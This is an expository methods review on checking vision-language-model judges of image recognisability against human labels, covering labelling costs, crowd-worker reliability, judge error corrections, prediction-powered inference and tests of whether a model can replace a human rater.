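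Requiring both Qwen3-VL-8B and the detector to accept an image lowered the share of wrong picks that passed in the first check to 11.0%. However, the rule kept the detector's bias, so it accepted only 77.9% of the correct picks, compared with 87.4% of the correct RL images. The two judges err in opposite directions, but averaging their gaps does not reliably cancel the errors. The average was −5.2 points in the first check, close to the human −5.5, but −3.4 in the second, when people found −6.5.

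A third human check tested how well this pair of judges selects images. For each prompt, the pair's choice was the first of eight randomly ordered images that both judges passed, or the first in the order if no image passed both. People rejected 8.4% of the choices that both judges had passed, and about one in five on position prompts. In the preliminary test, by contrast, a person had found all 50 passed images correct.

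The pair also missed good images. People judged its choice correct for 69.8% of the prompts, but when they looked through the same eight images, they found a correct one for 79.1%. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the labellers saw several images of the same prompt in a row and stopped at the first one they accepted, so each extra image gave them another chance to accept a wrong one.

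Judges may also do worse on some tasks than on others. Qwen3-VL-8B judged 60 images in which the generator had to write a given text. According to human labels, 81% of the images it passed were correct, and it passed 95% of the correct ones. *Verifier choice is a benchmark design variable* (Bhatnagar, 2026), a study of counting, found that every automatic judge it tested shrank the difference that people saw between two generators, and that some reversed it.

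The error rates for wrong picks come from judges with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Within one model family, the larger judge did only slightly better, but this does not show how a much larger or newer model would do. A study that uses such a model, as Rajan and colleagues did with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, needs to check that model's verdicts against human labels on images from each method it compares.

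## What human labels cost and how far they can be trusted

A researcher who uses a vision-language model as the judge still needs human labels to check it. Bhatnagar's team could label one or two thousand images themselves, but larger comparisons need paid participants, whose pay is often modest. Errors in the human answers are a harder problem, and some of them make an automatic judge look better or worse than it is.

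### The price of 40,000 judgements

Suppose researchers want to compare 20 networks at eight stages each, as in the work on model metamers. With 50 images per stage and five raters per image, they need 20 × 8 × 50 × 5 = 40,000 judgements. At the $7.50 per 100 images that Nanda and colleagues paid, they would pay participants $3,000 in total, plus platform fees.

Other studies point to similar or lower costs. *SATBench* (2022), in which people sorted altered photographs into 16 categories, paid participants $20 an hour and cost $3,860 including all fees. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) advertised a typical bonus of $4 for a task with 540 photos. At that rate, the bonuses for 40,000 judgements would total about $300.

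The $3,000 covers only the answers. Before collecting any, researchers usually need approval from an ethics board and a pilot study to check that the task works. Participants may also need practice (those in *SATBench* sorted 50 images first), and researchers have to replace people who fail the screening. These steps delay the results, whereas a program can score new images the day they are generated.

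Each new model also requires more human judgements. A 21st network would add 2,000, at a cost of $150. But if the new participants see a different mix of images than the original participants did, the two sets of answers may not be comparable.

A vision-language model costs far less. Ho and colleagues paid about 3 cents per 100 verdicts from Gemini 2.0 Flash. At that rate, one verdict on each of the 8,000 images would cost about $2.30. Buying five verdicts per image would add little, because repeated answers from one model are not independent. A newer model may well cost more, but even at 50 times the price, the total would be about $120.

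### HYPE, an early attempt at a standard

In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) tried to replace improvised surveys with a fixed procedure, which has two versions. Participants see real and generated images and decide which are real, so the procedure measures realism rather than recognisability.

The timed version flashes each image for half a second at first, then shortens the exposure after correct answers and lengthens it after mistakes. The score is the exposure time at which the participant settles, averaged over three blocks of 150 images. In the untimed version, each participant judges 50 real and 50 generated images, and the score is the share of wrong answers. A score of 50% means people cannot tell the two kinds apart.

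With 30 participants per image generator, the timed version cost about $360 and the untimed version about $60. Participants earned roughly $12 an hour in both. The untimed version cost about $2 per 100 judgements, which would reduce the cost of 40,000 to $800. It ranked the face generators in the same order as the timed version. It also separated the two worst, which the timed version could not do because people recognised their faces as fake even at the shortest exposure it allowed.

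To measure repeatability, Zhou and colleagues drew 30 participants at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score 10,000 times. The best generator of small celebrity faces scored 50.7%, with a 95% interval of 48.2% to 53.1%. They recommend 30 participants because the interval shrinks little beyond that number. This method measures how much the score depends on which people took part, but not whether it would change on another platform or with different images in the same session.

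FID, a widely used automatic score that compares the features a neural network extracts from generated and real images, had almost no correlation with the human scores across the six face generators (−0.03).

Kolchinski and colleagues, two of whom had worked on HYPE, then used HYPE's labels to build an automatic check of realism. It correctly predicted about 65% of the labels for faces generated by ProGAN and 66% for faces generated by StyleGAN. They describe this as matching the rate at which people agree with one another, which was 65.5% for ProGAN and 58.9% for StyleGAN.

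When people agree this weakly, their agreement rate is easy to beat. People labelled 62% of the StyleGAN faces "real", so a program that always answered "real" would have predicted the labels better than a second person did. On a further 400 faces with five raters each, the judge's score had a correlation of only 0.31 to 0.46 with the share of raters who answered "real".

Studies of recognisability have not settled on a common procedure, and the number of raters per image ranges from one to ten or more.

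### Guessing and inattention

The usual correction for guessing treats participants who guess because they cannot tell what an image shows the same as participants who click at random, perhaps without looking at it. It therefore attributes both kinds of response to the image being hard to recognise.

If 10% of raters click at random among 16 categories, an image that every attentive rater recognises scores 0.9 + 0.1/16, or about 91%. If the question is instead a yes-or-no one, such as "does this show a dog?", the random clickers say yes to pure static half the time, so static scores 5% even when every attentive rater says no.

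Zhou and colleagues screened participants before the main task with 100 images, some real and some generated. To qualify, people had to classify at least 65% of each kind correctly. The researchers calculate that one in 1,000 people guessing at random would get 65 of 100 right. Such a test also removes attentive people who are poor at spotting fakes, so the final score describes only people who are good at it. Researchers studying recognisability can avoid this by screening people with easy, unaltered photographs.

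*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) had 97 participants sort images in a laboratory rather than online, with a payment scheme meant to keep them motivated. Laboratory testing gives researchers more control, but it's slower and hard to repeat for every new network.

Bonuses for correct answers also encourage attention, and HYPE paid two cents for each correct answer. They are harder to use when nobody knows the correct answer. If researchers paid participants for matching the generating model's label, participants would try to guess that label instead of naming what they saw. The bonus should therefore depend only on answers about ordinary photographs mixed in with the generated images.

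### Few raters and ambiguous images

The number of raters needed depends on whether researchers want to know about a whole set of images or about each one. For a set of m images with k raters each, the variance of the average recognition score is

B/m + W/(mk),

where B is the variance between images in the share of people who recognise them, and W is the average variance of individual answers about the same image. This assumes that the answers come from many different people, so that no single rater has much influence.

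In the cost example, each stage has 50 images and five raters per image. If the average score is 50%, B and W add up to 0.25. When raters disagree to the same degree about every image, B is zero and the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. When each image is recognised by all of its raters or by none, W is zero and the standard error is 7.1 points, the same as with one rater per image.

One rater for each of 250 different images would cost the same and always give a standard error of 3.2 points. If researchers only want to rank networks and can easily make more images, they should add images before adding raters. They need several raters per image to check an automatic judge image by image.

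Extra raters correct individual mistakes. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time with three raters and 94% with five. With five raters, about 460 of the 8,000 images would still have the wrong label.

But some disagreement arises because the image is ambiguous. If 60% of people see a dog and 40% see a wolf, neither group has made a mistake, and adding raters only gives a more precise estimate of the split. A small sample can easily reverse the majority. If five raters were chosen at random, most of them would say "wolf" 32% of the time.

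### The other images in the session

People also judge an image differently depending on what else they see, as Raina and colleagues found by accident in their study of generated scenes. In the main experiment, 45 participants mistook 29.4% of the generated scenes for the photograph they had just viewed. In a follow-up, ten new participants from the same population mistook 54.5% of the same model's scenes for the original.

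The full model uses sharp details from the places where the participant looked and a blurred version of the whole photograph. The follow-up added two weaker kinds of scene, each made from only one of these. Participants answered "same" for 45.8% of the scenes made from the blurred version. They did so for only 8.4% of those made from the sharp details, because these often got the rest of the scene wrong.

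The researchers think that these obviously different scenes made the full model's scenes look closer to the originals, so participants became more willing to answer "same" (a criterion shift, in signal detection theory). This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody randomly assigned participants to sessions with and without the obviously different scenes.

Differences between individuals could also have contributed, as the follow-up had only ten participants. But the main experiment offers some evidence against this being the whole explanation. A separate group of 12 people there judged scenes generated from random locations and answered "same" 27.7% of the time, close to the larger group's 29.4%.

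Raina and colleagues welcome the change because it gives them more variation to explain, but it's a serious problem for anyone checking an automatic judge. The same judge could look too lenient in one experiment and too strict in the other. Suppose it accepts 40% of the full model's scenes. If people accept 29.4%, at least 10.6 of every 100 scenes are false positives. If people accept 54.5%, at least 14.5 of every 100 are false negatives.

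Choosing an object's name from a list is probably less vulnerable than answering "same" or "different", because participants do not have to decide how close is close enough unless there is a "none of these" button.

The safest design mixes images from all the networks in every session. When researchers add a new network, they can show its images together with some from the old networks and check whether the old networks' scores have changed. Repeating two old networks alongside the 21st would raise the extra cost from $150 to $450.

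### Dropping the images people disagree about

Researchers often keep only the images their raters agree on. Riccio and Tonella dropped 4% of their handwritten digits and 27% of their house numbers this way, and Ho and colleagues dropped 28% of the faces in their check on Gemini. The remaining labels are more reliable, but agreement with an automatic judge is then measured only on the easier images.

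This can change which judge looks better. In an invented example, people agree completely on 700 of 1,000 images and split 60% to 40% on each of the other 300. Judge A gives the majority answer for 95% of the clear images and 60% of the divided ones, while Judge B gives it for 92% and 80%.

| How researchers score the judges | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | 95.0% | 92.0% |
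| All images, against the majority answer | 84.5% | 88.4% |
| All images, against individual answers | 82.1% | 81.2% |

Judge A scores higher than judge B if researchers drop the divided images, but lower if they keep them and use the majority answer. With these accuracies, keeping the divided images puts B ahead only if they make up more than 13% of the set, so a filter like Riccio and Tonella's could reverse the order for the house numbers while leaving it unchanged for the handwritten digits.

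The last row uses the full distribution of answers. On a divided image, a judge agrees with 60% of people if it gives the majority answer and 40% if it gives the minority answer. This makes judge B's advantage on these images much smaller than under a majority vote, and judge A is slightly ahead again. The highest possible score by this method is 88% agreement with individual answers, which a judge would reach by always giving the majority answer. A second person would score 86%.

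The majority answer works when each image needs a single decision, such as whether to keep it as a software test. The full distribution of answers is better for predicting how often people will recognise an image, and it does not count a 60–40 split as a clear answer. Either way, researchers should report how many images they dropped and how the judge did on them. Publishing every individual answer would let others try a different rule.

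A filter with only two raters also lets through many images that people disagree about. If people split 60–40 on an image, two raters chosen at random will agree 52% of the time, and in nearly a third of those cases both will give the minority answer.

### Whether online participants still answer unaided

Human labels are useful as a check only if people supply them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) used a language model to summarise texts. Summarising is slow for a person and easy for a chatbot, so the estimate is weak evidence about tasks in which people click on a label such as "dog".

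Researchers have since also begun to worry about programs that complete a whole study. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite work by Westwood (2025) showing that model-generated answers can pass standard quality checks. In their own survey, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers reported seeing some that a language model had written.

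The platform seems to matter a lot. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. From copying, pasting and similar traces, they suspected that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, another recruitment platform, had used a language model for a written answer, compared with over 80% on MTurk. They had no proof in individual cases, but detection errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

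All their participants had an approval rate above 98%, while Riccio and Tonella required 95%. High approval rates therefore offer little protection against unreliable labels.

The best evidence on how often people get help from AI in online studies comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT weekly, with 712,930 submissions to studies. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over three years. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the submissions ChatGPT had helped with.

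About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so multiple-choice tasks are affected too. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, which helps to explain why a high approval rate is such weak evidence of reliable work.

The 1% figure could be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the study did not observe. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT. The figure averages over many kinds of Prolific study, so it may not hold for image labelling.

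For image tasks, the more direct evidence is about what AI agents can do, not how often they take part. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and three AI agents. The agents did about as well as people on two CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. In one, the participant picks out the pictures that show a given object, which is close to a test of recognisability. A correct answer on an easy picture therefore no longer shows that a person gave it.

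A classifier could still distinguish agents from people by how they worked. On the 13 tasks where people and agents scored about equally, it averaged 0.88 using features such as the order of clicks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With the task scores alone, it reached 0.55. Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human, so an independent replication would be valuable.

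Cheaper agents often fail to finish experiments. In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), four inexpensive models attempted ten psychology experiments in a web browser, and only 167 of 400 sessions passed all the completion checks. In a memory task, none of the 25 sessions with enough data showed above-chance recognition of pictures the agent had seen before, though the agents may still have been able to name the objects in them. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed more of the experiments, but the researchers ran it only once on each.

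The agents were also slow because they had to process a screenshot before each response. In a task with moving dots, they took about 12 times as long as people. An agent like this would probably miss a picture that appears for 300 milliseconds, as in the metamer experiments, and a person would have little time to copy it into a chatbot. Moving images are another obstacle. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a video check that 98% of Prolific respondents passed, compared with only 17% of AI agents.

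Brief exposures, a careful choice of platform and records of timing and clicks should therefore ensure that most answers come from people for now. These precautions are especially important when the labels are used to check an automatic judge, because a model's answers, unlike random noise, are likely to agree with the judge and make it look better than it is.

Suppose that people agree with a judge on 75% of images, another model agrees with it on 95%, and a share c of the supposedly human answers comes from that model. The measured agreement is

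0.75(1 − c) + 0.95c.

With c at 1%, agreement rises only to 75.2%. It rises to 83% with c at 40%, which is close to the early estimate for text summaries, and to 91% with c at 80%. A researcher who saw only the 91% might conclude that the judge could replace people, even though models had supplied most of the answers used to test it.

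## Combining a small human sample with automatic labels

Researchers with human labels for a few hundred images and automatic labels for thousands can calculate how often the two agree. They can also use the human labels to correct the automatic count of recognisable images and estimate the uncertainty of the corrected count. How well this works depends mainly on which images people labelled.

### Removing the judge's errors from a total

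As the comparison of image generators showed, a judge that accepts a share s of the images people recognise (its true-positive rate) and a share f of the rest (its false-positive rate) reports a total share of

p = sq + f(1 − q).

Here q is the true share, which people would recognise. Solving for it gives

q = (p − f)/(s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models used as judges. The correction for guessing is a special case in which s is 1 and f is the chance level.

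*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected share of good images is too high when few images are good, because the judge has many chances to make false positives. When most are good, false negatives outnumber false positives and the share is too low. For a judge that accepts 90% of good images (s = 0.9) and 30% of bad ones (f = 0.3), the two kinds of error cancel when the true share is 75%.

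### One face attack, two corrected figures

Gemini accepted 28.4% of the 4,240 faces that the PPA attack reconstructed from a ResNet18 classifier. Ho and colleagues measured Gemini's error rates on ordinary photographs and on reconstructions that people had labelled. Correcting the 28.4% figure with one set of error rates gives a very different result from correcting it with the other.

| Source of the error rates | s | f | Corrected success rate |
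|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from FaceScrub | 93.8% | 4.4% | 26.8% |
| Reconstructions that four people judged | 95.2% | 22.9% | 7.6% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from f. At the rates in the second row, an attack that never succeeded would still score 22.9%, so only 5.5 of the 28.4 points are evidence of success.

The second row rests on only 62 matching reconstructions and 153 non-matching ones. If Gemini had rejected just one more of the 153, the corrected rate would be 8.4%. Lee and colleagues approximate the variance of the corrected share as

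[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − q)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + q² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of images the judge labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of images that people rejected and accepted. With their adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval for this attack runs from 0% to about 16%. The 153 non-matching faces account for about 95% of the variance, so having Gemini judge more reconstructions would hardly narrow it.

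The 7.6% illustrates the method and is not a new estimate of the attack's success. The labelled faces came from ten set-ups and excluded those on which the raters disagreed. Gemini's error rates for this attack could be quite different from its error rates on those faces, and the interval does not account for this.

Pooled error rates can fit a particular attack badly. Gemini accepted 1.6% of the reconstructions from the attack with the MetFaces generator, and the same correction turns this into a success rate of −29%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points, sets negative results to zero. This is reasonable when a result is slightly negative by chance, but setting −29% to zero would hide a sign that the pooled error rates don't apply to these images.

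Corrected figures can also fall below zero when there are too few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, people had found only three titles that didn't exist in it, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

### Shared error rates cannot repair a comparison

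If researchers apply the same s and f to two methods, the correction divides the gap between them by s − f. As long as the judge accepts good images more often than bad ones, this widens the gap but cannot change which method is ahead.

In Bhatnagar's first check, for example, people put the images from reinforcement learning 5.5 points ahead of those a vision-language model had picked, but Qwen3-VL-8B put the picks 0.5 points ahead. Correcting both totals with Qwen3-VL-8B's average error rates over all 796 images puts the picks 0.7 points ahead, which is further from the human result. The correction fails because Qwen3-VL-8B accepted wrong picks much more often than other wrong images.

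*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the term "judge invariance" for the assumption behind shared rates. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close, because the formula then divides by a small number. Researchers comparing generators, attacks or defences therefore need human labels for images from each one.

### When human labels alone are better

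Once people have labelled images from the right source, researchers could ignore the automatic judge and report the share that people accepted. Lee and colleagues compare this with correcting the judge's estimate, using the same number of human labels for each and assuming unlimited automatic labels. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad images, the correction can be more precise only if that accuracy is above about 85%. At 90% accuracy, the correction is more precise only when the true share of good images is between about 17% and 83%.

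The face attack falls outside this range. If people had labelled 215 random reconstructions from this one attack and accepted 8% of them, the human labels alone would have given an interval of roughly 4% to 12%, half as wide as the one from the correction.

Lee and colleagues also tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to improve on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction is therefore most useful when researchers already have error rates from suitable images and cannot collect more labels.

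### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses the judge's average error instead of two separate error rates. The method requires human labels for a random sample of the images the researchers want to know about.

In an invented example, a generator has produced 10,000 images. The judge labels all of them, and people label 400 drawn at random, with these results:

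| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 204 | 36 |
| Judge rejects | 12 | 148 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the share that the judge accepts among the other 9,600 images. Suppose it is 61%.
2. Measure the judge's average error on the 400 images. The judge accepts 240 and people accept 216, so the judge is too high by 24 in 400, or 6 points.
3. Subtract this error from the judge's share. The estimate is 61 − 6 = 55%.
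4. Calculate the 95% interval, which extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 √(V/n + W/N).

In the example, n is 400 and N is 9,600. The judge's error on an image is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise. V is the variance of this error, which is 48/400 − 0.06², or 0.116. W is the variance of the judge's labels on the other images, which is 0.61 × 0.39, or 0.238. The interval is therefore 55% ± 3.5 points.

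| Labels used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels only | 61% | 60–62% |
| Human labels only | 54% | 49–59% |
| Both | 55% | 52–58% |

The automatic labels alone give the narrowest interval, but it ignores the judge's errors and here contains neither of the other two estimates. The combined interval stays valid however biased the judge is, because the random sample measures the bias and V/n accounts for the uncertainty in that measurement. If the judge accepted every image, its share would be 100% and its average error 46 points, so the combined estimate would be 54%, with the same interval as the human estimate.

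This guarantee holds only if the 400 images are a random sample, with no difficult images dropped. The judge must also not have been fitted to these labels, so a researcher who adjusts the prompt until the judge agrees with the 400 answers needs a fresh sample. The formula treats images as independent. If an attack produces several reconstructions of the same person, researchers should calculate the uncertainty by resampling people instead of images. The method estimates what these raters would have said about all the images, so it reproduces any leniency or carelessness on their part.

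### When automatic labels save human ones

With plenty of automatic labels, the combined interval is narrower than the interval from human labels alone if V is smaller than the variance of the human labels, q(1 − q). In the example, V is 0.116 and q(1 − q) is 0.248. Without the judge, researchers would need about 790 human labels to get an equally narrow interval, nearly twice as many as with it.

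The published counts from Bhatnagar's first check allow the same calculation for real images. With unlimited automatic labels, Qwen3-VL-8B would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 36% for the picks and 55% for the images from reinforcement learning. Estimating the judge's error separately for each group would prevent its leniency towards the picks from distorting the comparison. A judge can therefore reduce the amount of human labelling needed even if using it alone reverses the result.

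It is harder to reduce the number of human labels needed when people accept nearly all images or nearly none. If people accept 95%, the variance of their labels is only 0.0475. Suppose an automatic judge is 92% accurate, with its errors split evenly between false positives and false negatives. V is then 0.08, and using this judge would make the interval about 30% wider than using human labels alone.

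Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on seven problems, using datasets whose correct labels they already knew. In one, the aim was to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, using photographs that volunteers had labelled. This took 189 human labels with an image classifier and 449 without it. In the six problems where they compared the number of human labels needed, the method saved about 15% to 60% of them. Intervals based on the automatic labels alone missed the true value every time.

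A later version, *PPI++* (2023), deals with judges that would make the interval wider. It multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

estimate = human share + λ(judge's share on the other images − judge's share on the labelled images).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. Researchers choose λ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible, so a poor judge gets a weight near zero. In the example, the best weight is about 0.74, which narrows the interval from ±3.5 to ±3.2 points.

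Researchers cannot reuse an old sample for a new generator with either version. Suppose people would accept 20% of a new generator's images, and the judge in the example keeps its true-positive rate of 94.4% and false-positive rate of 19.6%. The judge would accept 34.5% of the new images. Subtracting the old average error of 6 points gives 28.5%, while Rogan and Gladen's correction gives the correct 20%. Lee and colleagues favour that correction for this reason. But its advantage depends on the error rates staying the same, and the results for reconstructed faces and selected images show that they often do not. Prediction-powered inference is the safer choice when researchers can draw a new random sample.

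### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Some researchers want to use a model's labels without correction. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether the model is a good enough substitute for a human rater. The test requires at least three people, who should label the same 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time. For each image, it compares how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out. The model's score is the share of images on which it does at least as well as that person, and the person's score is the share on which he does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. The model wins against this person if a significance test supports

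model's score > person's score − ε.

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of automatic labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. After a correction for multiple tests, the model passes if it wins against at least half of the human annotators.

A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Suppose one person agrees better with the others on 14 of 100 images, the model does so on 10, and they tie on 76. Counting ties for both, the person scores 0.90 and the model 0.86. If the person is a crowd worker, the threshold is 0.80, and the model does not win because its score is not significantly higher than that. If the person is an expert, the threshold falls to 0.70 and the model wins easily with the same answers.

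The test also rewards agreement with the majority, so a model that always gave the majority answer would get a perfect score. This suits studies that need one label per image, but not studies of how people's answers are divided. When people disagree a lot, the comparison becomes noisy and the model usually fails.

Two of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used contain images. In one, annotators scored photographs of skin lesions on five features, and two of the four models passed overall. All four passed on features related to colour but did poorly on those related to shape, such as asymmetry. Passing on one question is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass on another, even when the images are the same.

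Image studies often give different images to different people, which this test does not allow. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that needs at least three human labels per image, but the raters can differ between images. It repeatedly draws a random set of images and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if this increases disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which subtracts chance agreement as kappa does but works with any number of raters. About 100 images are often enough. Ho and colleagues' 300 faces, with four raters each, would meet these requirements. Riccio and Tonella's test images had only two raters each, which is too few.

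Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). The task closest to recognisability was CIFAR-10H, in which people name the object in small photographs. Replacing one of three human labels with one from Gemini 3.7 Flash raised agreement from 0.88 to 0.90, but replacing it with one from GPT-5.6 Luna lowered agreement to 0.65.

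The correct labels for these photographs are known, so the researchers could also check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence for the test on ordinary photographs, but passing on them does not show how well a model would do on optimised images.

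Their data on generated images are about preferences. In T2I-DPO, human agreement was 0.12, so disagreement was 0.88. A 10% increase in disagreement would lower agreement to 0.03, so a model could pass even if it removed most of the agreement. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. No published study appears to have used either test to decide whether a model can judge the recognisability of optimised images.

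Passing would also not make a judge safe for comparing two generators. Both tests average over all the images, so a judge could pass while being too lenient on one generator's images and too strict on the other's. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* uses a criterion more suitable for comparisons. It calculates each judge's net bias (false positives minus false negatives, as a share of all items) separately for each catalogue, and chooses the judge whose worst net bias is smallest. Prediction-powered inference subtracts this same average error, and researchers could calculate it for each generator.

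### Labelling the images on which judges disagree

To choose the more accurate of two judges, researchers need human labels only for the images on which the judges disagree. Suppose judges A and B label 1,000 images as recognisable or not and disagree on 100. People label those 100 and agree with A on 70 and B on 30. A is therefore right about 40 more images than B, so its accuracy on the full set is exactly 4 percentage points higher. Labelling the other 900 would not change this difference, because the judges are either both right or both wrong about each of them.

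*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) takes this idea further by creating disagreements instead of waiting for them. The method starts from a noise image and gradually changes it until two networks confidently assign it to different classes, for example "3" and "7". Whatever people answer, at least one of the networks must be wrong. Ordinary test images are much less informative, since good networks agree on nearly all of them. The method also needs no correct label in advance, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack assumes that the altered image keeps its original label.

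They made such images for nine models trained on handwritten digits. People rated how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present, so they could give every digit a low rating if they saw none. Models that had learned what images of each digit look like predicted these ratings better than models that had only learned to tell the digits apart, though no model fully accounted for them. The best model was built from variational autoencoders, the type of network that did poorly as a validator of software tests. Those validators measured only how familiar an image looked, while this model compares how well each digit would explain the image.

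Labels collected this way show which judge is better, but not how good it is. In the example with 1,000 images, A was right about 70 of the 100 disputed images. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 7%, if both judges were wrong about all the other 900, to 97%, if both were right about all of them.

The disputed images also give a misleading estimate of how many images people recognise. Suppose researchers label all 100 disputed images and 50 random images from each group on which the judges agree.

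| Group | Images | Labelled | People recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges accept | 700 | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Both judges reject | 200 | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Judges disagree | 100 | 100 | 40 (40%) |

People recognise 90 of the 200 labelled images, or 45%. But the sample contains every disputed image and only one in 14 of those that both judges accept. Weighting each group by its real size gives

0.7 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 69%.

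This works because the researchers know how likely each image was to be chosen for labelling. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte synthesised their images rather than sampling them from an existing set, so there are no group sizes to weight them by. These images can show that one judge fails where another succeeds, but the share that people recognise can't be used to estimate how much of a generator's ordinary output people would recognise.
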